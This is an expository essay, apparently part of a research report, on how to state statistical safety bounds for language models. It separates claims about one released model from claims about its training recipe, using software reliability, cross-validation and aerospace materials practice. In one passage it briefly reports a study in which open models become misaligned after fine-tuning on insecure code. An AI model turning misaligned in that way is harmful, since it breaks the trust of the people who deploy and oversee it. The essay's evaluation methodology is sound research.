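| Models of a kind | Developers and recipes, as well as runs, prompts and answers | The definition of the kind | Tests of models from many developers |

A factor is random here if the claim has to hold for untested values of it, and each random factor needs its own sample.

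### Describing what exists and predicting what comes next

The statistician W. Edwards Deming divided studies into two kinds in *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975). An enumerative study describes a set of things that already exist. For example, a buyer who tests samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay needs to know only about that ore. An analytic study guides action on the process that produced the things, to improve future results. For example, someone who compares two varieties of wheat uses this year's harvest only as evidence about which to plant in coming years.

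Deming tells them apart by imagining that everything is examined. Testing the whole shipload would establish how much the ore is worth, apart from errors in the test, but weighing every grain from this year's plots would still not settle which variety to plant next year, when the weather will be different.

A claim about a model's score on a fixed benchmark is enumerative, because running every question gives the exact score. A claim about the next model trained with the same recipe is analytic, because even perfect knowledge of the five existing models wouldn't determine the sixth model's failure rate. A claim about how often the model from run 3 will fail next year is partly analytic, because the model's weights already exist but it will be tested on prompts that don't exist yet.

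In an enumerative study, statisticians can make the sampling error as small as they like by taking a larger sample. Deming argued that nobody can calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study, because no amount of data is enough to predict future conditions. He quoted a letter from an airline saying that nine of its new aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of "thorough testing under all conditions" by the time they were in service. No past test could cover all future conditions, so Deming resolved to make experts specify the range of stresses in advance and explain that the results would be valid only within that range.

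By this standard a B-basis value is an analytic claim, because it covers material nobody has made yet. Engineers can still calculate one, but the 95% confidence holds only if future batches vary as the tested ones did. The reasons for expecting this come from the material specification and knowledge of the manufacturing process. Deming gives an example in which such knowledge was enough. On a railway that hauled iron ore pellets, two years of tests found little correlation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of pellets per car. Statistical theory couldn't show that this would still be true a year later, but the engineers and accountants were confident it would be and used the result.

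By the same reasoning, a claim about an unchanged recipe is safer than a claim about the next version, which deliberately changes the conditions. A new run of the same code on the same data repeats the old conditions about as closely as any industrial process can.

### Judging a model and judging a training method

*Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) makes a similar distinction within machine learning, using two imaginary products. One is an instrument that identifies blood cells. Its maker trains a classifier once, builds it into every instrument, and needs to know how accurate that classifier is. The other is an email program that learns to filter junk mail from the messages each user flags. Its maker never sees the filters its users end up with, so it has to judge the learning algorithm that will produce them.

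A released chatbot is like the blood-cell instrument, while a service that lets customers fine-tune their own models is like the junk-mail filter, because each customer's model comes from a new training run. The company running the service can't test those models in advance, so its safety claims have to cover the training procedure.

Dietterich lists four sources of variation that can mislead someone comparing learning algorithms: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm (such as the starting weights), and wrong labels in the test set. A tester can account for the test data and the wrong labels by considering the size of the test set and how the results would change with a different one. The tester has to run the algorithm several times to account for the training data and the internal randomness.

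McNemar's test shows what goes wrong otherwise. It compares two classifiers on the same test examples and uses only the examples that exactly one of them gets wrong. If $n_{01}$ and $n_{10}$ are the numbers of examples that only the first and only the second gets wrong, the statistic is

$$\frac{(|n_{01} - n_{10}| - 1)^2}{n_{01} + n_{10}}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose runs 3 and 4 from the five-run example had answered the same 2,000 prompts, and that both had failed on ten of them. Run 3 would then have failed alone on 6 prompts and run 4 alone on 42, which gives a statistic of 25.5. This is overwhelming evidence that the two models differ. But if someone had labelled run 3 "method A" and run 4 "method B", the same figure would look like proof that method A is safer, although both models came from one recipe.

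Dietterich still recommends McNemar's test for algorithms that are impractical to run more than once, since the alternatives he studied need repeated runs or produce too many false alarms. He adds that the test is appropriate only if the tester believes the variation from training data and internal randomness is small. That variation was not small for refusals in the models that Chang and colleagues studied.

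Sometimes there is too little data to set any aside for testing. According to Dietterich, people then often estimate how accurate their learning algorithm's classifiers usually are and assume that their own classifier is about as good. They are using an estimate about a population of models to answer a question about one model.

### What cross-validation estimates

Analysts make this substitution when they use cross-validation, often without noticing. In the usual version, the analyst divides the data into ten parts, trains a model on nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. The average of the ten error rates is the cross-validation estimate. The analyst then trains a final model on all the data and reports the estimate as that model's error.

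Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, asked which error this procedure really estimates. They define two. If $(X, Y)$ is the training data, $\hat f$ the model trained on it and $\ell$ the loss on a new example, then

$$\text{Err}_{XY} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(\hat f(X_{\text{new}}), Y_{\text{new}}\big) \mid X, Y\right], \qquad \text{Err} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{Err}_{XY}\right]$$

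$\text{Err}_{XY}$ is the error of the final model, which matters to someone about to use it. $\text{Err}$ is the average error over all the training sets the analyst might have drawn, which matters to a researcher comparing methods.

For ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to different training sets from the same population more accurately than it estimates the error of the model at hand. The final model's error depends only on its fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line. Given the inputs, the coefficients and residuals are statistically independent, so the estimate contains no information about whether this particular fit is better or worse than average.

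Suppose two analysts measure the same inputs but get different random noise in the outcomes. The first analyst could therefore estimate her model's error just as well with the second analyst's cross-validation result as with her own.

The proof covers only linear regression, and the difference is negligible when there are far more data points than coefficients. But the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes cross-validation in general as estimating an algorithm's average error over random training sets, not necessarily the error of the current model.

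Testing a finished model on new data measures $\text{Err}_{XY}$ directly, so the result doesn't apply there. It does apply to simple data splitting if the developer tests a model and then trains a replacement on all the data, including the test set. Bates and colleagues found that this retraining makes the confidence interval slightly too narrow for the replacement, but they don't consider it a practical concern in linear regression. It could be a larger concern for a language model, because retraining from scratch gives a new run with its own shift $b_i$, and the test results would describe the earlier run rather than the model users receive.

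### The next version and models of a kind

Software engineers have long had to make claims about a program they are still changing. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes one way to do this, called reliability growth modelling. Testers record how long each successive version runs before it fails, programmers fix the fault, and a statistical model extends the trend to the current version. The predictions have often been good, but they depend on the trend continuing, and a new debugging team or an added function could break it. A single bad fix could also reduce the program's reliability by any amount.

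The cautious alternative is to treat a program as new after every fix and count only the tests it has passed since. Claims about a developer's next model deserve at least as much caution, because a new version may have different training data, a different architecture and many times more weights, which is a far bigger change than a bug fix. Tests of earlier versions can still show how much failure rates have changed from one release to the next. But a developer has perhaps a handful of releases, and they aren't a random sample, because the developer built each one in response to problems with the last. A bound calculated from them is best treated as a forecast until someone has tested the new model.

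A claim about a kind of model, such as "Open models become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code", covers many developers' recipes, so the unit of inference is at best the recipe. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in two of 12 models. If the 12 were a random sample of independent models, the exact 95% interval for the share affected would be 2% to 48%. But several belong to the same families, and DeepSeek-V3.1 appears both in its finished form and as its base model, so the real uncertainty is larger.

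If the claim covers only models that exist today, the study is enumerative, because someone could in principle list and test them all. If it also covers models that developers have yet to train, it faces the question of how learning algorithms will perform on new problems, given evidence from a few old ones. Dietterich calls this perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. He notes that the simple tests researchers had tried ignore the uncertainty within each problem. A survey of models has to allow for the same kind of uncertainty, because each model's failure rate is itself an estimate.

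### Programs that somebody could have written

Averaging over models that nobody has trained has a precedent in software reliability. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. If each program failed on one in a thousand inputs and the failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on only one in a million.

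Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, showed why this calculation is too optimistic. They imagined a population of programmers who could have written the program, and defined $\theta(x)$ as the share of that population whose programs would fail on input $x$. Teams that work independently are then random draws from the population. For a given input, the chance that two such programs both fail is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs $X$ that occur in use gives

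$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \text{Var}[\theta(X)]$$

The first term is what independence would predict. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Training runs fit this scheme well. Suppose that 98% of prompts never cause a failure and that the other 2% are hard, with a 70% chance of defeating any given run:

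| Prompts | Share of use | One run fails | Two separate runs both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | 2% | 70% | 49% |
| All | 100% | 1.4% | 0.98% |

If failures were independent, both runs would fail on 0.02% of prompts (1.4% of 1.4%). The true figure is 50 times as high, although nothing connects the two runs. When one run fails, the prompt is probably hard, so the other run is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and colleagues give a similar example with five inputs and four possible programs. A random program fails on 0.58% of demands, and both programs in a random pair fail on 0.37%, compared with 0.003% if failures were independent.

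In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it compared 27 versions on a million test cases, and simultaneous failures were far more common than independence would allow. Voting still helped, making groups of three versions about ten times as reliable on average as single ones. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the population average did not guarantee the reliability of any particular system.

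Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the difficulty functions for methods A and B, a covariance takes the place of the variance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A(X)]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B(X)] + \text{Cov}[\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)]$$

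If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance can be negative, and the programs then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. In the study of refusals by Chang and colleagues, even models trained on different data tended to fail on the same prompts. Debugging may also make versions more alike, a trade-off that *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines. Models could similarly become more alike if their developers train them to resist the same published jailbreaks.

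Littlewood and Miller also pointed out that the roles of inputs and programs can be exchanged. Instead of giving one prompt to two runs, a tester can give two random prompts to one run. If $\phi$ is a run's overall failure rate, the chance that both prompts cause a failure is

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma_b^2$$

The extra term is the between-run variance. In the five-run example, $\mu^2$ is 1.96 squared percentage points and $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.43, so two failures from one randomly chosen run are about 22% more likely than if the results were independent. Results from the same run are correlated for the same mathematical reason that separately written programs fail together.

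For conventional software, the population of possible programs is mostly hypothetical. Littlewood and colleagues note that estimating $\theta(x)$ would take a large number of independently written programs, which no real project has. With trained models, anyone with the resources can draw another member of the population by running the training recipe again. The share of Jordan's 60,000 networks that misclassified a given photograph directly estimates $\theta$ for that photograph.

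### Whether other runs matter for a released model

A developer might answer that none of this concerns its released model, which is one fixed set of weights that anyone with access can test as much as they like. A user of run 3 will never encounter run 4's failures. On this view, the other models the recipe might have produced are no reason to doubt tests of the released one, just as the fact that the builders could have built a worse bridge is no reason to doubt a bridge's load test.

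Established practice supports this argument. The airworthiness rule makes an exception when someone tests a specimen of each item, and nuclear engineers have tested software in a similar way. If a reactor's protection system failed on one demand in a thousand, it would have only a 1% chance of handling 4,600 random demands without a failure. Passing such a test therefore gives 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in a thousand. Littlewood and colleagues report that engineers completed a test of this type for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The calculation requires realistic demands, but it doesn't involve any other program.

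Statisticians can check how much the other runs should influence an estimate for run 3. When a model is one of several from the same recipe, the best estimate of its true failure rate lies between its own measured rate and the average for all the runs. The weight on its own result is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m} = \frac{0.43}{0.43 + 0.07} = 0.86$$

Run 3 failed on 0.8% of its prompts and the average over runs was 1.4%, so the estimate is

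$$0.86 \times 0.8 + 0.14 \times 1.4 \approx 0.9\%$$

The other four runs move the estimate by only about 0.1 points. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the uncertain value of $\sigma_b^2$. Over the 95% interval for $\rho$ given earlier, the weight on run 3's own result ranges from about 0.6 to 0.98, and the estimate from 1.0% to 0.8%. The number of prompts matters more. If run 3 had only 100 prompts, the weight would be 0.24 and the other runs would largely determine the estimate. The weight would rise to 0.98 with 20,000 prompts, and the developer could ignore the other runs.

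For the behaviour that the developer tested, then, the objection is right. It is weaker for behaviour that the developer did not test. Suppose the failure rates in the example were for harmful requests hidden in long documents, and the developer had tested the other four runs for this but not run 3. All that anyone would know about run 3 is that it came from the same recipe. The other four rates have a mean of 1.55% and a standard deviation of 0.72 points. A 95% upper prediction bound for one more run is

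$$1.55 + 2.353 \times 0.72 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{4}} \approx 3.4\%$$

The 2.353 is the t value for three degrees of freedom, and the square root allows for the new run's shift and the error in the mean of the other four. The bound of 3.4% is nearly three times the 1.2% from testing run 3 directly.

Run 3's good results on other tests would do little to lower it, because a run's score on one test may barely predict its score on another, as Jordan found for images.

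When a gap in testing is known, the developer can close it by testing run 3 on hidden requests. If the claim is about the released model, someone who has to choose between testing 2,000 prompts of a neglected kind and training another run should choose the prompts. But users will also find uses that no tester thought of. For those uses, the spread between runs that researchers have measured on other unusual inputs gives a rough idea of how much runs may differ. It doesn't give the average failure rate for a behaviour that nobody has tested in any run.

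Another problem with the objection is that much of the evidence in a safety argument comes from other sets of weights. A developer may choose a safety method because it worked in published experiments on small models, or rely on an outside evaluation of an earlier checkpoint. Red teams may start from attacks that succeeded against the previous version. Each of these applies a result from one training run to another, so the argument depends on between-run variation even if nobody calculates it. Eckhardt and Lee observed the same habit among hardware engineers, who usually predict a particular device's reliability from tests of other devices of its type.

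Other training runs are nearly irrelevant to a bound that comes entirely from enough direct tests of the released weights, and a developer shouldn't have to widen such a bound because another run did worse. Other runs become relevant if any step in the argument depends on a different model. A developer can show which case applies by stating which results come from the released weights and which come from elsewhere.

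### A million copies of one model

For a claim about the recipe, a model is a sample of one, even if it runs on many thousands of chips and answers millions of people, because every copy has the same weights and the same shift $b_i$.

Suppose one in ten training runs of a recipe produces a model with a serious hidden flaw. If a million users each had a separately trained model, about 100,000 of them would have a flawed one, with a standard deviation of 300. If they all use copies of a single model, there is a 90% chance that no user has a flawed model and a 10% chance that every user does. The expected number is still 100,000, but the standard deviation is 300,000. The correlation $\rho$ between copies is 1 for this flaw, so the design effect formula gives a million copies an effective sample size of 1.

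Aircraft parts are more like separately trained models than like copies of one model. A weak panel in one aircraft is evidence about other panels from its batch, but parts from later batches may be sound. Copies of a model all have the same weights, so a jailbreak found on one copy threatens all of them.

Copying doesn't reduce the information about the released model itself. If a million copies each answer a thousand varied requests, the developer can estimate that model's failure rate from a billion answers, subject to any clustering among the prompts.

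The copies also do not always fail at the same moment. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. This arrangement tolerated 82% of software-caused failures, because many faults appeared only when the machine was in a particular state and the copies were rarely in the same state. In another experiment they cite, retrying with a slightly altered input failed between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Chatbots vary in a comparable way because they choose words randomly, so one copy may refuse a request that another has just answered.

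This variety helps only when the model usually behaves well on a prompt. In the earlier example, a released model gives a harmful answer 70% of the time to one prompt in seven and never to the others, so its overall failure rate is 10%. If three copies voted on whether to answer, at least two would make the harmful choice 78.4% of the time on the bad prompts, and the overall failure rate would rise to 11.2%. On prompts where a single copy fails 10% of the time, the same vote would cut failures to 2.8%. More copies would strengthen both effects, since a larger vote follows the model's usual behaviour more closely.

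### Stability under retraining in aviation rules

Aviation regulators now face the question of what counts as the population for AI as well as for composites. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes it as the first part of a two-stage plan, meant to prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the European Union's AI Act.

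EASA's earlier concept paper on guidance for machine-learning applications includes an objective on the stability of learning algorithms. A learning algorithm is stable if it produces a similar model when training is repeated under slightly different conditions. Dietterich notes that adding or deleting a few training examples can greatly change a classifier, and that this is a serious problem for decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions.

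Stability in this sense is a property of the training recipe, even if every aircraft carries an exact copy of one approved model, so testing that model directly can't establish it. A manufacturer would have to train several models with that recipe and compare them, and the result would depend heavily on the test used. For example, the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained would look very stable on ordinary photographs and much less so on pixelated ones.

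Evidence of stability would be most useful when the manufacturer retrains the model after approval, for instance to add data from a new airport. If earlier retraining had changed the model's behaviour very little on the relevant stress tests, old test results would be reasonable evidence about the update. If it had changed the behaviour a lot, the manufacturer would have to test the update as a new model.

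## Estimating run-to-run variation when there is only one full-scale run

A bound on a training recipe needs several complete training runs, because a single run gives no estimate of between-run variance. Few developers can pay for several runs of a large model. Chang and colleagues estimate that each 7-billion-weight run by Madaan and colleagues took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a type of data-centre chip. The ten runs together would have taken 17 years on one such chip.

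Those models were small and briefly trained by current standards. Each was trained on 210 billion tokens, whereas pretraining now often uses tens of trillions, as Yamaguchi and colleagues note. The compute needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens. A model of the same size trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.4 million A100-hours, and one with ten times as many weights about 14 million. Matching the smallest sample for a B-basis value would require 18 runs, and so 18 times as many A100-hours.

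Researchers limit repeat runs to save compute even at much smaller sizes. Yamaguchi and colleagues needed about 1,136 A100-hours to train a 3-billion-weight model on 21 billion tokens, and they ran nearly all their configurations only once.

A developer who can't afford a second full-scale run can try to estimate run-to-run variation from repeated post-training runs, repeated training runs of small models, or checkpoints from the one full-scale run.

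### Repeating only post-training

Post-training took about 4% as much compute as pretraining in the models of Chang and colleagues, so a developer could repeat it many times. This works as a substitute only if most of the variation between models arises in post-training. For refusals it did not. Of the 51% of the variance in average non-refusal rates that arose within a recipe, post-training contributed only 19 points. The true standard deviation is therefore larger than repeats of post-training suggest by a factor of

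$$\sqrt{\frac{51}{19}} \approx 1.6$$

This factor is very uncertain. Pairing the opposite ends of the 95% intervals for the pretraining and post-training shares gives factors of 1.2 and 2.5, a crude range because the two shares do not vary independently. The second judge's labels give 1.7. The factor is 2.3 for refusals of harmless prompts and about 3.5 for failure rates on single prompts, so a developer would need a separate factor for each behaviour. All of these estimates come from models with a billion weights.

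Run-to-run variation affects rankings of attacks more. Chang and colleagues looked at cases where one jailbreak template succeeded 10 to 20 points more often than another. The order reversed 2.2% of the time on a second post-training of the same pretrained model, and 25.3% of the time on a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe. For leads of more than 20 points, the figures were 0.05% and 8.9%. A developer who repeated only the post-training would conclude that the ranking was almost certain.

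Repeating post-training is the correct design for a narrower claim about several updates that a developer plans to build on one pretrained model. The pretraining run is then a fixed factor, and the post-training runs are the population. The repeats have to vary whatever the updates will vary, including any new post-training data.

### Repeating small models

With small models, a developer can repeat the whole recipe, pretraining included. The assumption is that the spread among small models carries over to the full-size one. For refusals, the evidence across sizes comes from one data recipe. It shows how much more closely two models' refusal profiles correlate when the models share a pretraining run:

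| Weights | Gain in correlation from sharing a run | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.204 | 0.189–0.218 |
| 300 million | 0.211 | 0.198–0.224 |
| 1 billion | 0.171 | 0.160–0.183 |

The apparently lower figure for a billion weights could be due to chance variation between pretraining runs. The intervals allow only for the choice of prompts, and each size has just three runs. Chang and colleagues tested 25 recipes at a billion weights, also with three runs each, and the gain ranged from 0.145 to 0.209. Some of that range must come from chance variation between runs, so a difference of 0.04 between sizes could too.

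A straight line through the three points, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts a gain in correlation of 0.09 at 100 billion weights. But with only three points, the 95% prediction interval runs from −0.75 to 0.93, which excludes almost nothing. Also, calculating a bound requires the spread in the failure rates themselves, not the gain in correlation.

Some behaviours may barely occur in small models, as the experiments on insecure code suggested, and the recipe may have to change with size. Yamaguchi and colleagues lowered the learning rate for their 7-billion-weight models to keep training stable, even though they designed the study to compare sizes. A developer can partly test the assumption by repeating runs at three or four sizes and checking whether the spread changes steadily. This check becomes less reliable the further the full-scale model lies beyond the largest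 size repeated.

### Using late checkpoints

Late checkpoints need no extra training, but they all share the run's own shift $b_i$, so their spread leaves out the variation that a bound on the recipe has to cover. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured both kinds of spread when they used three seeds to compare 3-billion-weight models with and without their warm-up. The table gives the average change that the warm-up produced, with the standard deviation across checkpoints after the ± sign:

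| Measure | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | SD across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag score (points) | +3.6 ± 0.2 | +3.4 ± 0.3 | +2.7 ± 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Grammar score (points) | −0.3 ± 1.0 | +0.1 ± 1.9 | +0.9 ± 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Error in recalling a list (lower is better) | −0.073 ± 0.024 | +0.014 ± 0.022 | −0.040 ± 0.044 | 0.044 |

With only the first seed, the improvement in recall would have looked reliable, because it was three times the spread across checkpoints. With the second seed, recall got slightly worse. On the grammar test, by contrast, scores varied more across checkpoints than across seeds. Three seeds give only rough standard deviations, but there is no sign here of a fixed ratio that a developer could use to convert checkpoint spread into seed spread.

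### How engineers borrow variability

Aircraft engineers have a similar cost problem. They test a material in stages, from small specimens up to a complete structure. *Laminate Statistical Allowable Generation for Fiber-Reinforced Composite Materials Lamina Variability Method*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a typical programme as having nearly 1,000 tests at the lowest stage and a single full-scale test at the highest. Between these stages, engineers test laminates, which are stacks of sheets laid at several angles. They can afford to test only a few, and with so few specimens the usual formula gives bounds that are too low to be useful.

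The lamina variability method borrows the scatter from a larger set of tests on the same material in a simpler lay-up, the lamina. It works with the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$B = \bar{x}_1\left(1 - K \times \max(CV_1, CV_2)\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $CV_1$ come from the few laminate specimens, $CV_2$ comes from the lamina tests, and $K$ depends on both sample sizes. With five laminate and 18 lamina specimens, $K$ is 2.228, compared with 3.407 for five laminate specimens alone.

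Suppose five laminate specimens from one batch have a mean strength of 500 MPa and a CV of 5%, and the lamina tests give a CV of 6%. The ordinary formula gives a B-basis value of 415 MPa. The lamina variability method gives 433 MPa, because its smaller factor more than offsets the larger CV. If the five specimens had happened to be unusually alike, with a CV of 2%, the ordinary formula would have given 466 MPa, but the lamina variability method would still have given 433 MPa because it uses the lamina CV.

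The method borrows only the scatter, and the mean still comes from a single batch that may be stronger or weaker than most. The factor $K$ allows too little for this difference between batches because it treats the five specimens as independent draws. The justification for the method is therefore empirical. The FAA study calculated bounds from single batches of six material systems from three manufacturers and compared them with bounds from several batches. The single-batch values were about 90% of the three-batch values, so they were conservative.

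Engineers use this method only as a last resort, when a sample has fewer than 16 specimens. They treat the results only as estimates, and the organisation behind CMH-17 has not approved the method. It assumes that laminates vary no more than the lamina, and tests on composites have supported this assumption.

The handbook itself permits a simpler kind of borrowing, which is to raise an implausibly small scatter to an assumed minimum. Experience with composites suggests a true CV of at least 6%, and Chavez-Salas gives the rule:

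| Measured CV | CV used in the calculation |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | 6% |
| 4% to 8% | Half the measured CV, plus 4% |
| 8% or more | The measured CV |

The 18 specimens in the NPL example had a CV of 4.2%. The rule raises it to 6.1%, which lowers the B-basis value from 515.9 MPa to about 495 MPa. Engineers do not apply the rule to data that fail the test for differences between batches, because an assumed minimum CV does not correct for differences the test has detected.

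### What would justify the same step for AI

A minimum of 6% is workable because composites made to a specification vary by broadly similar amounts, and engineers have many multi-batch datasets to confirm it. The amount of variation between training runs is much less consistent. The standard deviation between runs was under 1% of the average error rate for Jordan's 64-pass image classifiers and about 6% of the average non-refusal rate for the models that Chang and colleagues trained. For the small Turkish model, it was around 70% of the average failure rate on one behaviour test, even after subtracting the noise from having only 50 trials. No single minimum would suit all three, so an assumed spread would have to be specific to one behaviour and a narrow class of recipes.

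A developer would need a one-sided assumption like the one behind the lamina variability method, namely that the full-scale model's recipe varies no more from run to run than the recipes that supplied the spread. Researchers could check this as the FAA study did. They would take recipes with several runs each, treat each recipe as if it had only one run, calculate a bound with the borrowed spread, and count how often the bound held for the runs they had set aside. The 25 data recipes with three pretraining runs each would allow such a test for refusals at a billion weights. At the size of the largest models, the test needs a second run, the expense the developer wanted to avoid, so developers will have to judge whether the assumption still holds at that size.

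### A bound with an assumed spread

Suppose the developer in the five-run example has trained only run 3, which failed on 16 of 2,000 prompts, or 0.8%. The developer repeats the post-training to get four versions and finds that their true failure rates have a standard deviation of about 0.43 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.6 to allow for pretraining gives an assumed standard deviation $\sigma_b$ of 0.69 points between complete runs.

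If $\sigma_b$ were known, the upper bound for 90% of runs would be

$$r + 1.645\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2} + 1.282\,\sigma_b$$

where $r$ is the measured rate and $\sigma_e$ is its standard error from the choice of prompts, here 0.20 points. The middle term allows for the chance that run 3 was a lucky run with lucky prompts. The last term moves from the average run to the rate that 90% of runs stay below. The result is

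$$0.8 + 1.645\sqrt{0.69^2 + 0.20^2} + 1.282 \times 0.69 \approx 2.9\%$$

The bound depends mostly on the assumption:

| Multiplier for pretraining | Assumed SD between runs | Bound for 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (post-training only) | 0.43 points | 2.1% |
| 1.2 | 0.52 points | 2.4% |
| 1.6 | 0.69 points | 2.9% |
| 2.5 | 1.08 points | 4.0% |

Testing run 3 on a million prompts instead of 2,000 would lower the bound only from 2.9% to 2.8%. The 0.43 is also uncertain because it comes from four post-trainings. The true standard deviation among post-trainings could plausibly be nearly three times as large, which would raise the bound to about 6.7%. The formula also assumes that failure rates follow a normal distribution across runs, which the measured rates in the example gave some reason to doubt.

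The figure is still useful because it shows that a developer claiming "under 1%" for the recipe would have to defend a between-run spread far smaller than any in the table. But the 95% confidence holds only if the assumed spread is right, so "estimate" is a better word for the figure than "bound", as it is for materials.

### What current guidance asks evaluators to report

Recent official guidance is mostly about testing a model that already exists. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2, which covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. In the companion report AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues recommend a mixed model that treats the tested AI models as fixed, so its intervals do not apply to another training run of the same recipe.

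In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises outside evaluators to run several trials per test item, calculate how many items the test needs, and report standard errors or intervals with every result. It also advises them to record the model version, provider, test code version and settings. A reader of such a report could reconstruct the lower layers of the design (the prompts and the answers) and would know which model the evaluator tested.

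That list of records has no entry for training runs or seeds. An outside evaluator could rarely fill one in, because only the developer knows how many runs there were. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also leaves out of its scope both the interpretation of results and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most safety bounds are based on tests of that kind. The Network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. An evaluator can show this by repeating the test on the same weights, but the repeat gives no information about a second training run.

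Some researchers already disclose more. Yamaguchi and colleagues state how many times they ran each configuration, say that the extra seeds changed both the starting weights and the data order, and report the spread across seeds next to the spread across checkpoints. A developer could include the same facts in a system card, the report it publishes with a model, without revealing anything about the training data.

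### What a stated bound should declare

A reader can't tell which population a bound covers from the percentage alone. At a minimum, the developer should state the unit of inference, the number of units in each layer, and the factors held fixed. For run 3, the declarations for a claim about the released model and a claim about the recipe would look like this:

| | Released model | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
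| Claim, with 95% confidence | It fails on at most 1.2% of prompts | At least 90% of runs fail on at most 2.9% of prompts |
| Unit of inference | Prompt | Training run |
| Pretraining runs | 1 | 1 |
| Post-trainings | 1 | 4 |
| Prompts per model | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Answers per prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Held fixed | Weights, temperature, prompt distribution | Training data, code, settings, rule for choosing a checkpoint, temperature, prompt distribution |
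| Assumed, not measured | Nothing about other runs | Between-run standard deviation of 0.69 points, from four post-trainings and a factor of 1.6 measured on much smaller models |

The number of pretraining runs is 1 in both columns. This doesn't weaken the claim about the released model, because that claim doesn't extend to other runs. For the claim about the recipe, the estimate of the spread between pretraining runs must have come from somewhere else, and readers can use the last row to judge whether to accept it.
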